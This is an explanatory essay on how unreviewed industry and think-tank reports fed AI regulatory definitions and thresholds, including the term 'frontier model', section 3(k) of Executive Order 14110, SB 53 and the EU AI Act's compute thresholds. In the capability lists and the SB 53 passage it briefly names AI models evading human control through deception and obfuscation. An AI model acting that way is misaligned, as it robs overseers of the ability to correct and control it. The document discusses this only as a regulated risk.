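# How unreviewed industry safety reports shape regulatory definitions and thresholds

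## Unreviewed industry reports and the routes by which they enter rules

An unreviewed industry report is a technical or policy document that AI company staff write, at least partly, and publish without independent peer review. Since 2023, officials and legislators in the United States and Europe have adopted AI rules that share definitions, numbers and test methods with such reports. It is often unclear how much the drafters took from the companies and how much the lack of review matters.

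One example is the threshold of 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps) for training AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper first published in July 2023, discusses which models a regulator should cover. One option it describes is any model whose training took more than some amount of computation, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, though it makes no "definite recommendation". Less than four months later, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, until the Commerce Department settled on other conditions (Federal Register, 2023).

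### Peer review and the kinds of report

In peer review, an academic journal or conference sends a manuscript to a few specialists who had no part in the work before deciding whether to publish it. These referees, who are usually anonymous, judge whether the methods are sound and the evidence supports the conclusions. They can ask for new analyses or recommend rejection. They rarely rerun experiments or go through the raw data, and they mostly trust that the work happened as described. Peer review therefore doesn't guarantee that a paper is correct, and many unreviewed reports are correct, but an unreviewed report hasn't faced critical questions from an outsider with some power to hold up publication.

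The system card is the type of report closest to ordinary science. A developer publishes it with a model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The developer picks the tests, runs most of them and decides which results to publish. A referee without access to the model could examine the reasoning but check little else.

A safety framework is a company's policy stating which capabilities would trigger which precautions. It consists mostly of promises, so peer review doesn't suit it well. But each capability threshold (a level of ability at which extra safeguards apply) rests on a guess about how a model could cause harm, and outsiders can test such guesses.

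Companies also post preprints, research papers that appear online before peer review or without it. Some later pass review in altered form, so a regulator who relies on a preprint may be using a version that differs from the reviewed paper.

White papers argue for a policy and often have mixed authorship, which can make them hard to classify. *Frontier AI Regulation* is an example. Eight of its 24 authors gave an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere For AI, the research arm of the company Cohere. The others came from universities, think tanks and a law firm, but two of the three people with the largest credited role in writing and directing the paper worked at OpenAI. A note on the first page states that authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor endorsement by anyone's employer, so it would be a mistake to call 10^26 "OpenAI's number". Anderljung and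 colleagues also warned of an "ongoing risk" that regulation drawing on private-sector expertise would tilt towards industry, and they wanted academics and civil society to give detailed input before any government acted on their proposals.

### The rules in question

A handful of legal and voluntary instruments come up again and again:

- Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.
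- The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers them a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance; Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and six vice-chairs led the work on its safety chapter.
- In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks.
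- California's SB 53, in force as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish a safety framework and comply with it.
- New York's RAISE Act, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, also regulates developers of "frontier models", roughly the most capable general-purpose models.
- Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites companies to let the government examine advanced models before release.

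### Five routes into a rule

Rule drafters can copy a report's wording, numbers, or test methods. They can also order a company to follow its own document. Sometimes officials write a rule because a report alarmed them, but take none of the rule's content from it.

Legislatures routinely copy wording. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook of legal definitions of AI, draws on conversations with legislative staff and policy drafters, who often reused definitions "wholesale" or with light changes and had little insight into the assumptions that came with them. The handbook's introduction argues that American legislators now need finished definitions more than they used to, because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. That is somewhat overstated, since Congress can still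 expressly delegate a definition to an agency, but the added pressure on legislators does make ready-made text more valuable to busy drafters.

Numbers pass from reports into rules even more easily. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, explain why regulators use them. A hiring algorithm has one purpose and a fairly predictable set of harms. A general-purpose model can write legal documents, children's stories or code, and these uses have little in common except the underlying model, with its size and training computation. Regulators like these properties because they are easy to define and measure, though they are often poor proxies for harm. Numbers also lose their caveats quickly. Order 14110 did treat 10^26 as provisional, but it doesn't mention that the same figure had appeared in a white paper as an illustration.

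Test methods enter rules with less notice. The European Code lists "human uplift studies" and "model organisms" among its examples of acceptable evaluations. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a harmful task with a model's help than without it. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a bad trait so that they can study that trait. AI companies have used both methods in their own safety research, and the Code gives no source for either. In the United States, Order 14110 borrowed in a more open-ended way. It required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its failures. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of whatever red-teaming they had already done on certain dangers, such as biological weapons and software exploits. Ranjit Singh,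 who wrote the handbook's entry on the order, judges that it largely formalised what the companies were already doing.

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, according to AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework gains legal force even though the statute doesn't copy its wording. The company can revise it, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The statute also lets a developer use a system card as the transparency report that must accompany each new model.

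The route by which a report merely prompts a rule is the hardest to establish. Fortune (2026) reported in May 2026 that the White House was studying an executive order on how companies should have advanced models evaluated before release. The advocacy group Encode noted that news of the plan came while officials were meeting technology companies about Mythos, an Anthropic model, and other models that might threaten cybersecurity. Order 14409 followed within a month. This timing is consistent with the idea that companies' disclosures about these models prompted the order, but it is the only evidence in these two accounts. Any such influence did not extend to definitions. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order left its central term, "covered frontier model", undefined. The National Security Agency and other agencies were to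 develop a classified process for deciding which models qualify.

### How strong is the evidence of borrowing?

Claims that a report shaped a rule vary greatly in strength. The strongest rest on a documented link, where the rule, or someone who drafted it, names the report as a source. A textual link is weaker, where the rule repeats distinctive wording or a number from an earlier report without naming it. The weakest is a parallel, where the report and the rule share an idea that both may have taken from elsewhere.

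Documented links between reports and rules are scarce. Under the European Code, companies must report to the EU's AI Office, for each model, how far their security measures align with relevant guidance. The Code names the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* as an example of such guidance, but RAND is a non-profit research organisation, so this link is to a think tank rather than to industry. SB 53 has a closer link to industry. In its findings, the California legislature wrote that the major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice". This documents the influence of company frameworks in general, but not of any particular one.

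Most of the interesting cases rest on textual evidence, but an earlier date and similar wording don't prove that a rule borrowed from a report. The term "foundation model" is an example. Order 14110 covers models "trained on broad data" that generally use "self-supervision", meaning that the model learns by predicting parts of its own training data. *Frontier AI Regulation* has almost the same words, but it was quoting the 2021 Stanford University paper that coined the term, and the order's drafters could have gone to that paper directly. SB 53 also draws on Stanford's definition, as Cavello and colleagues show. The Stanford paper was itself a preprint, so an unrefereed definition did enter American rules, but it came from a university rather than from industry.

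People can also carry ideas between industry and government. Tantum Collins, who co-wrote the white paper, had worked on AI and national security at the White House science office, according to GovAI's *Tantum Collins*, and at Biden's National Security Council, according to Penguin Random House's *Tantum Collins*. Before entering government, he had spent five years at Google DeepMind. Neither biography mentions a role in drafting the order. His career makes influence plausible, but it could as easily have run from government into the white paper as from a company, through the white paper, into government. The link is clearer in Europe, where Markus Anderljung, the white paper's first-listed author, was one of the six vice-chairs on the Code's safety chapter. If a phrase from the paper appears in the Code, the most likely explanation may be that he favoured it both times. Even that would not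 show company influence, because his affiliations on the paper were with two think tanks.

Consultation is another route, and it leaves few traces in the final text. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) summarises reporting by Politico that RAND helped to draft Order 14110, in particular its reporting requirements. The ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee later wrote to ask about RAND's part in the order. If the reporting is right, the 10^26 figure could also have entered the order through advisers, who could have taken it from the white paper, from the conversations that produced the white paper, or from their own calculations.

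The current text of *Frontier AI Regulation* was revised on 7 November 2023, a week after Biden signed the order. Any argument about the order that relies on the paper's exact wording therefore has to use the July version.

Better evidence of copying would be a dated draft of the rule, a drafter's own account, or an oddity that appears in both the report and the rule. Scholars who study how old manuscripts were copied rely on shared mistakes because two scribes can easily choose the same sensible phrase independently but seldom make the same mistake. A shared threshold that is a round power of ten is weaker evidence, because two drafters could also choose it independently.

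### When a rule leaves its terms open

Companies can have as much influence over a rule when drafters leave its terms undefined as when drafters take its content from an industry source. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, published by Just Security, describes how this happens. A law requires a system to be accurate or open to human oversight, for example, and leaves a standards body or an agency to specify what that means. When the specification comes late or never, the company must still show compliance, so it decides for itself what counts as accurate enough and writes that down. If a dispute later reaches a regulator or a court, the company's document may be the only detailed account of the requirement.

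The essay's main example is the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. European standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline for the technical standards, and the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act to 2027 and 2028. Meanwhile, providers were working out their own definitions. The essay partly blames underfunding and industry members of standards groups who gain from loose wording, but it mainly blames a shortage of people fluent in both engineering and law. Hardly anyone can say which of the engineers' test protocols would satisfy a legal phrase such as "human oversight".

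The examples in the Just Security essay vary in strength. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is good evidence that missing benchmarks do damage. A risk-scoring algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against about 26,000 families, and there was no published error limit that might have forced an earlier correction. But the tax authority ran the system, so the scandal doesn't show a company writing its own law. American employment law is partly a counterexample. Congress banned discriminatory hiring without saying how to measure it, and federal agencies filled the gap with detailed guidelines in 1978, so governments can do this work when they choose to. The essay's claim about courts is a forecast, and it cites no judgment in which a company's paperwork became the accepted meaning of an AI law.

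The essay does offer a useful test, which is whether a regulator can use the rule to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. The interim red-teaming clause in Order 14110 fails this test because companies reported whatever tests they had happened to run. The European Code does better. Signatories define their own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable, and signatories must justify them to the EU's AI Office and provide evaluation results with random samples of the model's output. SB 53 falls between the two. The statute defines a catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which gives Californian officials a fixed standard to apply. But it contains no measure of when a model becomes capable of causing such harm, so officials must start from the threshold the developer chose.

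## "Frontier model" and the list of dangerous capabilities

Any rule for the most capable AI models must define which models it covers, and since 2023 these have usually been called "frontier" models. In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, complained that OpenAI had coined the term and that the UK government had "let the AI industry set the agenda" for its international summit on AI safety. OpenAI probably didn't coin the term, but Stilgoe had a point about the industry's influence on what it has come to mean.

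### From cutting-edge to dangerous

Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post prompted by Stilgoe's complaint, searches databases of news and academic articles for the phrase. The earliest uses it finds are from 2018, and many are Chinese. In March 2018, China Daily reported that China's science minister wanted experts to tackle "frontier AI-related science issues". The earliest journal articles, from 2019, are also by Chinese researchers. In these texts "frontier" means little more than "cutting-edge". The search didn't cover company blogs or policy papers, so AI companies may have used the phrase early too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who asked Stilgoe for his source, understood that the phrase was in use before anyone properly defined it.

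The first proper definition Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper of July 2023. Anderljung and colleagues applied the term to highly capable foundation models (broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks) that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". They avoided "general-purpose AI" because the EU's draft AI Act already used it. In January 2024, Anderljung and colleagues wrote on the website Lawfare that the paper had "introduced the term". But the term already existed, and the paper gave it a new meaning, in which a model is at the frontier partly because it might be dangerous.

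The author list doesn't settle whether that sense came from industry. Three of the six people who set the paper's direction worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the other three worked at universities or research institutes. The paper lists the six alphabetically, so Anderljung's first place doesn't indicate his share of the work. The two corresponding authors were Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and Anton Korinek, of the Brookings Institution. But GovAI's *Webinar* names Anderljung and OpenAI's Cullen O'Keefe as the lead authors, and another author, Yonadav Shavit, gave Harvard as his affiliation but did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. OpenAI also published the paper on its own website on 6 July. The paper therefore looks like a joint product of company policy staff and outside researchers, and it doesn't show who wrote which sentence.

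### Two UK definitions

The UK government began with a definition based on danger. In September 2023 it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce, a team set up to evaluate advanced models, the Frontier AI Taskforce. The Taskforce explained the change by pointing to "potentially significant frontier risks" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The government's announcement, as quoted by Making Science Public, defined the models as having capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". GovAI's July summary of the white paper gives the same definition, and the two texts match for twenty consecutive words. The white paper itself has "severe risks" instead, so whoever wrote the announcement almost certainly worked from the summary. However, Anderljung and two colleagues wrote that summary for GovAI, a non-profit, so the immediate source was a think tank.

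The definition didn't last. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which introduced the November summit at Bletchley Park, instead describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can handle many different tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It says this builds on "existing definitions used by various civil society and corporate actors", but doesn't name them.

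The most likely corporate source is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had announced on 26 July. The Forum's founders defined frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The UK acknowledged drawing on corporate definitions in general, and the similar wording suggests that the Forum's was one of them. If so, the summit definition is a clearer case of industry wording in a government text than anything the UK took from GovAI.

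The UK government did make one important change to the Forum's wording by adding "match or" before "exceed". Under the Forum's definition, no model that its founders were then selling could count, because the most advanced existing model can't exceed itself. The change allowed current products to count. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples.

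Another difference is that Anderljung and colleagues identified frontier models by what they might be able to do, while the UK's summit text identified them by how they ranked against other models. The white paper had suggested rank only as a proxy. Because nobody could reliably predict which models would be dangerous, regulators might start with those that advance the state of the art. The UK made this proxy the definition, which is easier to apply because officials can compare test scores without having to show that a model is dangerous. But a model able to help with a weapon would drop out of the category once competitors overtook it, though it would be no less dangerous. If "today" in the definition instead means October 2023, the category now includes many unremarkable models.

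### The white paper and section 3(k)

Section 3(k) of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), defines the models it covers as "dual-use foundation models" instead of "frontier models". It lists three examples of dangerous tasks, while the white paper lists four examples of dangerous capabilities.

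| Danger | Anderljung and colleagues | White House, section 3(k) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons" | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" so that non-experts can "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons of four kinds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Cyberattacks | "Harnessing unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm" | "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", with many possible targets |
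| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |
| Disinformation | "Producing and propagating highly persuasive, individually tailored, multi-modal disinformation with minimal user instruction" | No counterpart |

The lines on human control match most closely. The order turns the verb into a noun, adds "or oversight" and changes "and" to "or", which are edits a lawyer might make to a borrowed phrase. Both texts also use "through means of", an awkward mix of "through" and "by means of" that two drafters are unlikely to have written independently.

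The cyber lines look less alike, but a footnote in the white paper mentions harm from the "automation of vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which closely matches the order's wording. This is weaker evidence, since security specialists often use those terms.

The order's line on weapons uses the verb "synthesize", which fits a nerve agent but is an odd word for making a nuclear bomb. The drafters may have started from a phrase about biological and chemical weapons and then widened it to the four types that governments usually group together as CBRN. That phrase could have come from the white paper, but many people were worried about AI and chemical or biological weapons in 2023, so the drafters could have found something similar elsewhere.

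This argument has a gap, because the white paper's wording in the table comes from the November revision, which is slightly later than the order. GovAI's July summary already listed chemical weapons, software vulnerabilities, disinformation and "evading human control", so the four-part list is older than the order. But the summary doesn't include the odd phrase "through means of", so the argument from that phrase holds only if the July version of the paper also used it.

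Other parts of section 3(k) clearly came from elsewhere. It covers models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to "security, national economic security, national public health or safety". Those words come from the definition of critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which the order cites two definitions earlier. The phrase "barrier of entry" also has a near match outside the white paper. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, told the White House science office that AI could "lower the barrier to entry for non-state actors to cause harm". They also wrote of "dual-use" models and "cyber operations", as the order does. These are stock phrases in national security writing, which two documents can easily share, so the overlap proves little.

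The order's list leaves out disinformation, though its opening section names disinformation among the harms of irresponsible AI, and other parts deal with labelling and watermarking AI-made content. The UK made a similar choice, leaving misinformation to other international and domestic processes and focusing the summit on misuse and loss of control. No drafter is known to have explained the American omission. One guess is that reporting duties tied to persuasive speech would have looked like censorship. The ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee later made that kind of accusation anyway, writing that the people and organisations behind the AI rules had helped the administration censor social media posts.

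The evidence linking the white paper to section 3(k) is textual. The shared wording on human control makes the link fairly strong, but no drafter is known to have confirmed it.

### Authors in and around government

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) sent the white paper's definition to the White House science office on 7 July 2023, in response to its request for public comments. Their submission, *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, cited the white paper as the source and added that any binding regulation "would require a much more precise definition". Fist, who also co-wrote the white paper, made a separate submission with two colleagues on 20 July. These documents show that the ideas reached one White House office almost four months before the order, but not that anyone there used them.

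On the American side, the personal links between the white paper and the order are weak. Tantum Collins's work at the White House doesn't show that he helped draft the order. RAND reportedly did help, but it isn't among the affiliations listed in the white paper.

The UK connections are much closer. Anderljung spent much of 2022 on secondment to the Cabinet Office, advising on the UK's approach to AI regulation, according to 80,000 Hours. His GovAI colleague Jonas Schuett had also advised the UK government on the subject. Divya Siddarth joined the Frontier AI Taskforce on secondment in September 2023 to help develop evaluations of AI's social effects. Sara Hooker, of Cohere For AI, was on the panel that commented on the summit's discussion paper. On 30 October, the Taskforce announced that it had recruited Jade Leung, one of the three people credited with the largest roles in the white paper,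 from OpenAI, where she had worked partly on "frontier AI regulation". The announcement includes no start date, so she may have arrived after officials had settled the summit definition.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if the authors had carried their wording into government. They had more links to the UK, but the UK's summit definition is closer to the Frontier Model Forum's than to theirs. The order matches their list of capabilities most closely, but none of them is known to have helped write it.

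### What the definition was good for

Anderljung and colleagues described their definition as "lacking in sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes" and said it was unclear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. They also doubted parts of their list. For instance, finding software vulnerabilities might help defenders more than attackers, and it was unclear whether models would come to deceive their users. To them, the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities dangerous enough to meet the definition.

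Like most legal definitions, section 3(k) includes no such doubts. The drafters did add some precision. A model had to have at least "tens of billions of parameters" (the numbers a model learns in training), and it had to show dangerous performance or be easy to modify so that it would. Adding safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous capability didn't exempt a model. But the drafters left "easily", "substantially" and "serious risk" undefined.

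Three kinds of model show where these definitions give awkward results.

The white paper excludes narrow biology and chemistry models even when they are dangerous, on the grounds that more targeted laws suit them better and that it is easier to hold someone liable for building a dangerous tool on purpose. Yet its first evidence that AI might help non-experts make weapons comes from a narrow drug-discovery system. When researchers told that system to look for toxic molecules, it proposed more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. A referee might well have asked why a result from an excluded type of model supports a rule for foundation models. Section 3(k) also leaves out narrow models, because it requires broad training data and a wide range of uses. However, the order had a separate reporting trigger for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The UK didn't call narrow models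 "frontier", but its summit covered them if they had dangerous capabilities.

Small models distilled from large ones are harder to deal with. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, which can pass on much of its ability at low cost. In a related example from the white paper, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 in 2023 trying to recreate ChatGPT by training a Meta model on answers from an OpenAI model. A distilled model that kept a dangerous ability would meet the white paper's definition whatever its size, but a regulator who looked only for record-setting models would miss it. Anderljung and colleagues expected to widen the scope later for this sort of reason. The UK's scope excluded "sub-frontier foundation models", which would leave out a distilled model slightly behind the leaders. Section 3(k) would exclude one with eight billion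 parameters however dangerous it was. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did address the problem, with a clause on models distilled from a frontier model.

The reverse case is a leading model in which nobody has found a dangerous ability. The UK definition covers it automatically. The white paper's definition probably does too, because the paper uses "could" so that precautions would apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. That is a sensible precaution, but it means almost no leading model would fall outside the definition. The paper concedes that nobody can test a foundation model for every task, so a developer could never prove that a dangerous ability was absent. Section 3(k) would exclude the model if it lacked the ability and couldn't easily gain it. But a developer with a large enough model would still have had to report, because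 the order's interim reporting threshold was based on training computation.

### "Frontier" in current law

Legislators have since mostly avoided making possible danger the test of coverage. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than a set amount of computation. It lists dangerous capabilities separately, in its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and certain serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control. The list includes all three of the order's dangers and again omits disinformation. A Californian developer can therefore tell whether the law applies without deciding whether its model is dangerous, but it must assess those dangers once it is covered.

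The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that, at the federal level, Executive Order 14409 contains no public definition, so coverage depends on the National Security Agency's judgment.

The EU's AI Act uses "general-purpose" rather than "frontier" as its legal category. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* quotes the Act as defining general-purpose models by "significant generality" and the ability to do many distinct tasks competently. Extra duties apply to models with systemic risk, a category based on "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This is almost the UK's summit definition, and EU negotiators reached their provisional deal on the Act about a month after the summit. The only link is the similar wording, and "match or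 exceed" is ordinary English. Still, four AI companies published the earliest known version of this wording in July 2023, and a very similar version now helps determine which models face the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose AI.

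## Training-compute thresholds and proposed replacements

Nobody can check whether a model will "match or exceed" its rivals before the model exists, so the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. American drafters set a threshold ten times higher. These compute thresholds, the amounts of training computation above which a rule covers a model, now largely determine which developers must comply with the main AI safety laws. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers track and limit their progress using a different measure, perplexity, and Anthropic replied within two weeks.

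### Counting operations

A language model consists of parameters, and developers train it on text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Comparing the prediction with the real token and working out how to adjust every parameter takes about four more operations each. This gives a standard rule of thumb:

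training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The model would face the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose AI, but California wouldn't count it as a frontier model.

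The rule of thumb should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models are a fraction of the total. It also covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results.

Another way to estimate compute is to start from the hardware. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did this in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* to put a price on the thresholds. He assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip can perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second, runs at 40% of that speed in practice and costs $2 an hour. At that rate, a chip performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 35 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. He then added 50% for bugs and failed runs, for a total of $104 million. By the same method, the 400-billion-parameter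 model would cost a little under $40 million.

| Threshold | Rule | What it triggers | Rough cost at Clark's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Order 14110, for models trained mainly on biological sequences (revoked) | Reports to the government | $100,000 |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines on general-purpose AI | Status as a general-purpose model, if the model is versatile enough | $100,000 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Extra duties for systemic risk | $10 million |
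| 10^26 | Order 14110 (revoked) | Reports to the government | $104 million |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Status as a frontier model | $104 million |

### From an appendix to a statute

In Appendix A of the 2023 white paper, Anderljung and colleagues looked for a way to tell before training whether a model might be dangerous, but they knew of no rigorous method. Compute was the simplest option they listed, because it correlates with the breadth and depth of a model's capabilities, and they inferred that it correlates with danger too. They had data for the link to capabilities but couldn't have had any for the link to danger, because by their own account no broadly capable model yet seemed to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

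The appendix doesn't explain why the threshold should be 10^26 and not 10^25 or 10^27. The only clue is a footnote estimating that this much compute would cost nearly $100 million or more. The figure is first given as an example of a trigger, above which a model "has the potential" to be dangerous, and a page later as an example of an exemption, below which small and academic developers could be sure that the rules didn't apply to them. A law with a single threshold uses it for both purposes, even though they need different evidence. A trigger only requires some reason to think that large models might be dangerous, while an exemption requires some reason to think that smaller ones aren't.

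Anderljung and colleagues recognized that better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so a model just below a fixed threshold becomes more likely to be dangerous over time. They suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as new models' benchmark scores show how far algorithms have improved, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. They also worried that one developer might openly release a model trained below the threshold and another might train it further, past the threshold. One possible solution was to set minimal requirements for openly releasing models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold amount.

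Section 4.2(b) of Order 14110 included neither safeguard. It required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations. Regular updates could have served the same purpose as a formula, but President Trump revoked the order before Commerce had completed a rule. The drafters closed one loophole that the appendix doesn't mention. The section counted both integer and floating-point operations, and the White House defined both terms, so a developer couldn't stay below the threshold by using integer arithmetic.

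SB 53 uses the same figure as the order and the same phrase, "integer or floating-point operations", so California's drafters very likely worked from the order or from a text that copied it. The evidence that the order took its figure from the white paper is much weaker. It consists of a shared round number, and it holds only if the July 2023 version of the paper had the same figure as the November revision.

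California's SB 53 restored some of the lost safeguards in another form. It counts the computation from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, so it covers a developer that takes someone else's open model past the compute threshold. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which protects small companies more directly than a compute threshold does. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

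### Two unrelated uses of 10^23

The origin of the order's threshold for biological models is harder to trace. This threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, and was one-thousandth of the general threshold. The order gives no reason for the figure, and neither does Appendix A, since the white paper leaves out narrow biology models.

A lower threshold for biology makes sense in principle. A model that learns only about proteins doesn't use computation to learn French grammar or tax law, so it can become dangerous in its own field at a much smaller size. This doesn't explain why the threshold should be a thousand times lower rather than a hundred or ten thousand. At Clark's prices, a training run at the biology threshold costs about $100,000, which many university laboratories could afford. The claim that compute thresholds don't affect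 academics is therefore true only of the general threshold.

The EU also uses 10^23, for nearly the opposite purpose. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Specialised models, such as those for transcription or weather forecasting, don't count even if they exceed the threshold. The overview adds that a model with about a billion parameters would typically reach the threshold if trained on a large dataset. By the rule of thumb, it would need about 17 trillion tokens.

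The order applied the 10^23 threshold to certain specialised models, while the EU uses it to identify general-purpose ones. Nothing suggests that either took the figure from the other, and the match at 10^26 could also be a coincidence.

### The EU's lower line

The European Commission says in its published questions and answers on the Act that the 10^25 threshold is meant "to capture the most advanced models". It estimates that training a model with that much compute costs tens of millions of euros. That is a few times Clark's estimate, which shows how much such estimates depend on assumptions about chips and efficiency. The Commission's explanation doesn't show that the most advanced models begin at 10^25 rather than at, say, half that.

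After a Commission press conference on the rules, Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply* called it "completely unclear" for whom the stricter rules were intended. Clark predicted that the threshold would cover far more companies than the EU expected. He reasoned that very few firms had spent $100 million on one training run, but many had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French company Mistral. Clark wasn't a neutral observer, since the EU rules were certain to cover his own company, but he seems to have been right. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which it has the power to do, but it hadn't committed to a change.

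Whether a regulator should raise or lower a compute threshold over time depends on what the threshold is for. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to catch models that might be dangerous, and a given level of danger takes less computation every year, so their threshold would fall. The Commission wants to single out the most advanced models, which use more computation every year, so its threshold should rise. The same difference separates the white paper's definition of a frontier model, which is based on danger, from the UK summit's, which is based on rank. The AI Act mixes the two by using a measure of rank to decide which models pose systemic risk. If the EU raises its threshold to keep pace with the most advanced models, it will drop models as capable as those it was worried about in 2023, but leaving the threshold unchanged will require it to supervise a growing number of models that are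 well behind the leaders.

### The case for counting compute

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can tell in advance whether it will cross it. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites the AI Act's reasoning that training takes "considerable planning", including the allocation of computing resources before it begins. A test of dangerous capabilities can't give this advance warning because it can't be run until the model exists. A developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it has, but can still argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

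Anderljung and colleagues also favored compute because it is simple and objective, and because any developer that can afford a very large training run can also afford to comply. A start-up that adapts an existing model for dentists does not need to hire a lawyer to find out whether it has built a frontier model.

The arithmetic behind a compute threshold is objective, but the developer supplies the inputs. Willison's blog quotes a correction by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. Anthropic had contacted him to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of its leading models in early 2025, "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. That is plausible and fits Clark's prices, but an outsider who doesn't know the model's size, its training data or the number of chips can only make a rough estimate. For closed models, a compute threshold therefore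 still relies on what the company reports, though an inspector with access to the records could check the reported number.

### What a fixed line misses

The most serious problem is that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, as the research group Epoch AI explains. Anderljung and colleagues raised this problem themselves. The table assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The true rate is uncertain and varies by task, but three is a reasonable figure for illustration. The table follows a model that needed exactly 10^26 FLOP in late 2023, with chip prices held constant.

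| Date | Compute needed for the same capability | Cost at Clark's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | $104 million |
| Late 2024 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | $35 million |
| Late 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $12 million |
| Late 2026 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | $4 million |

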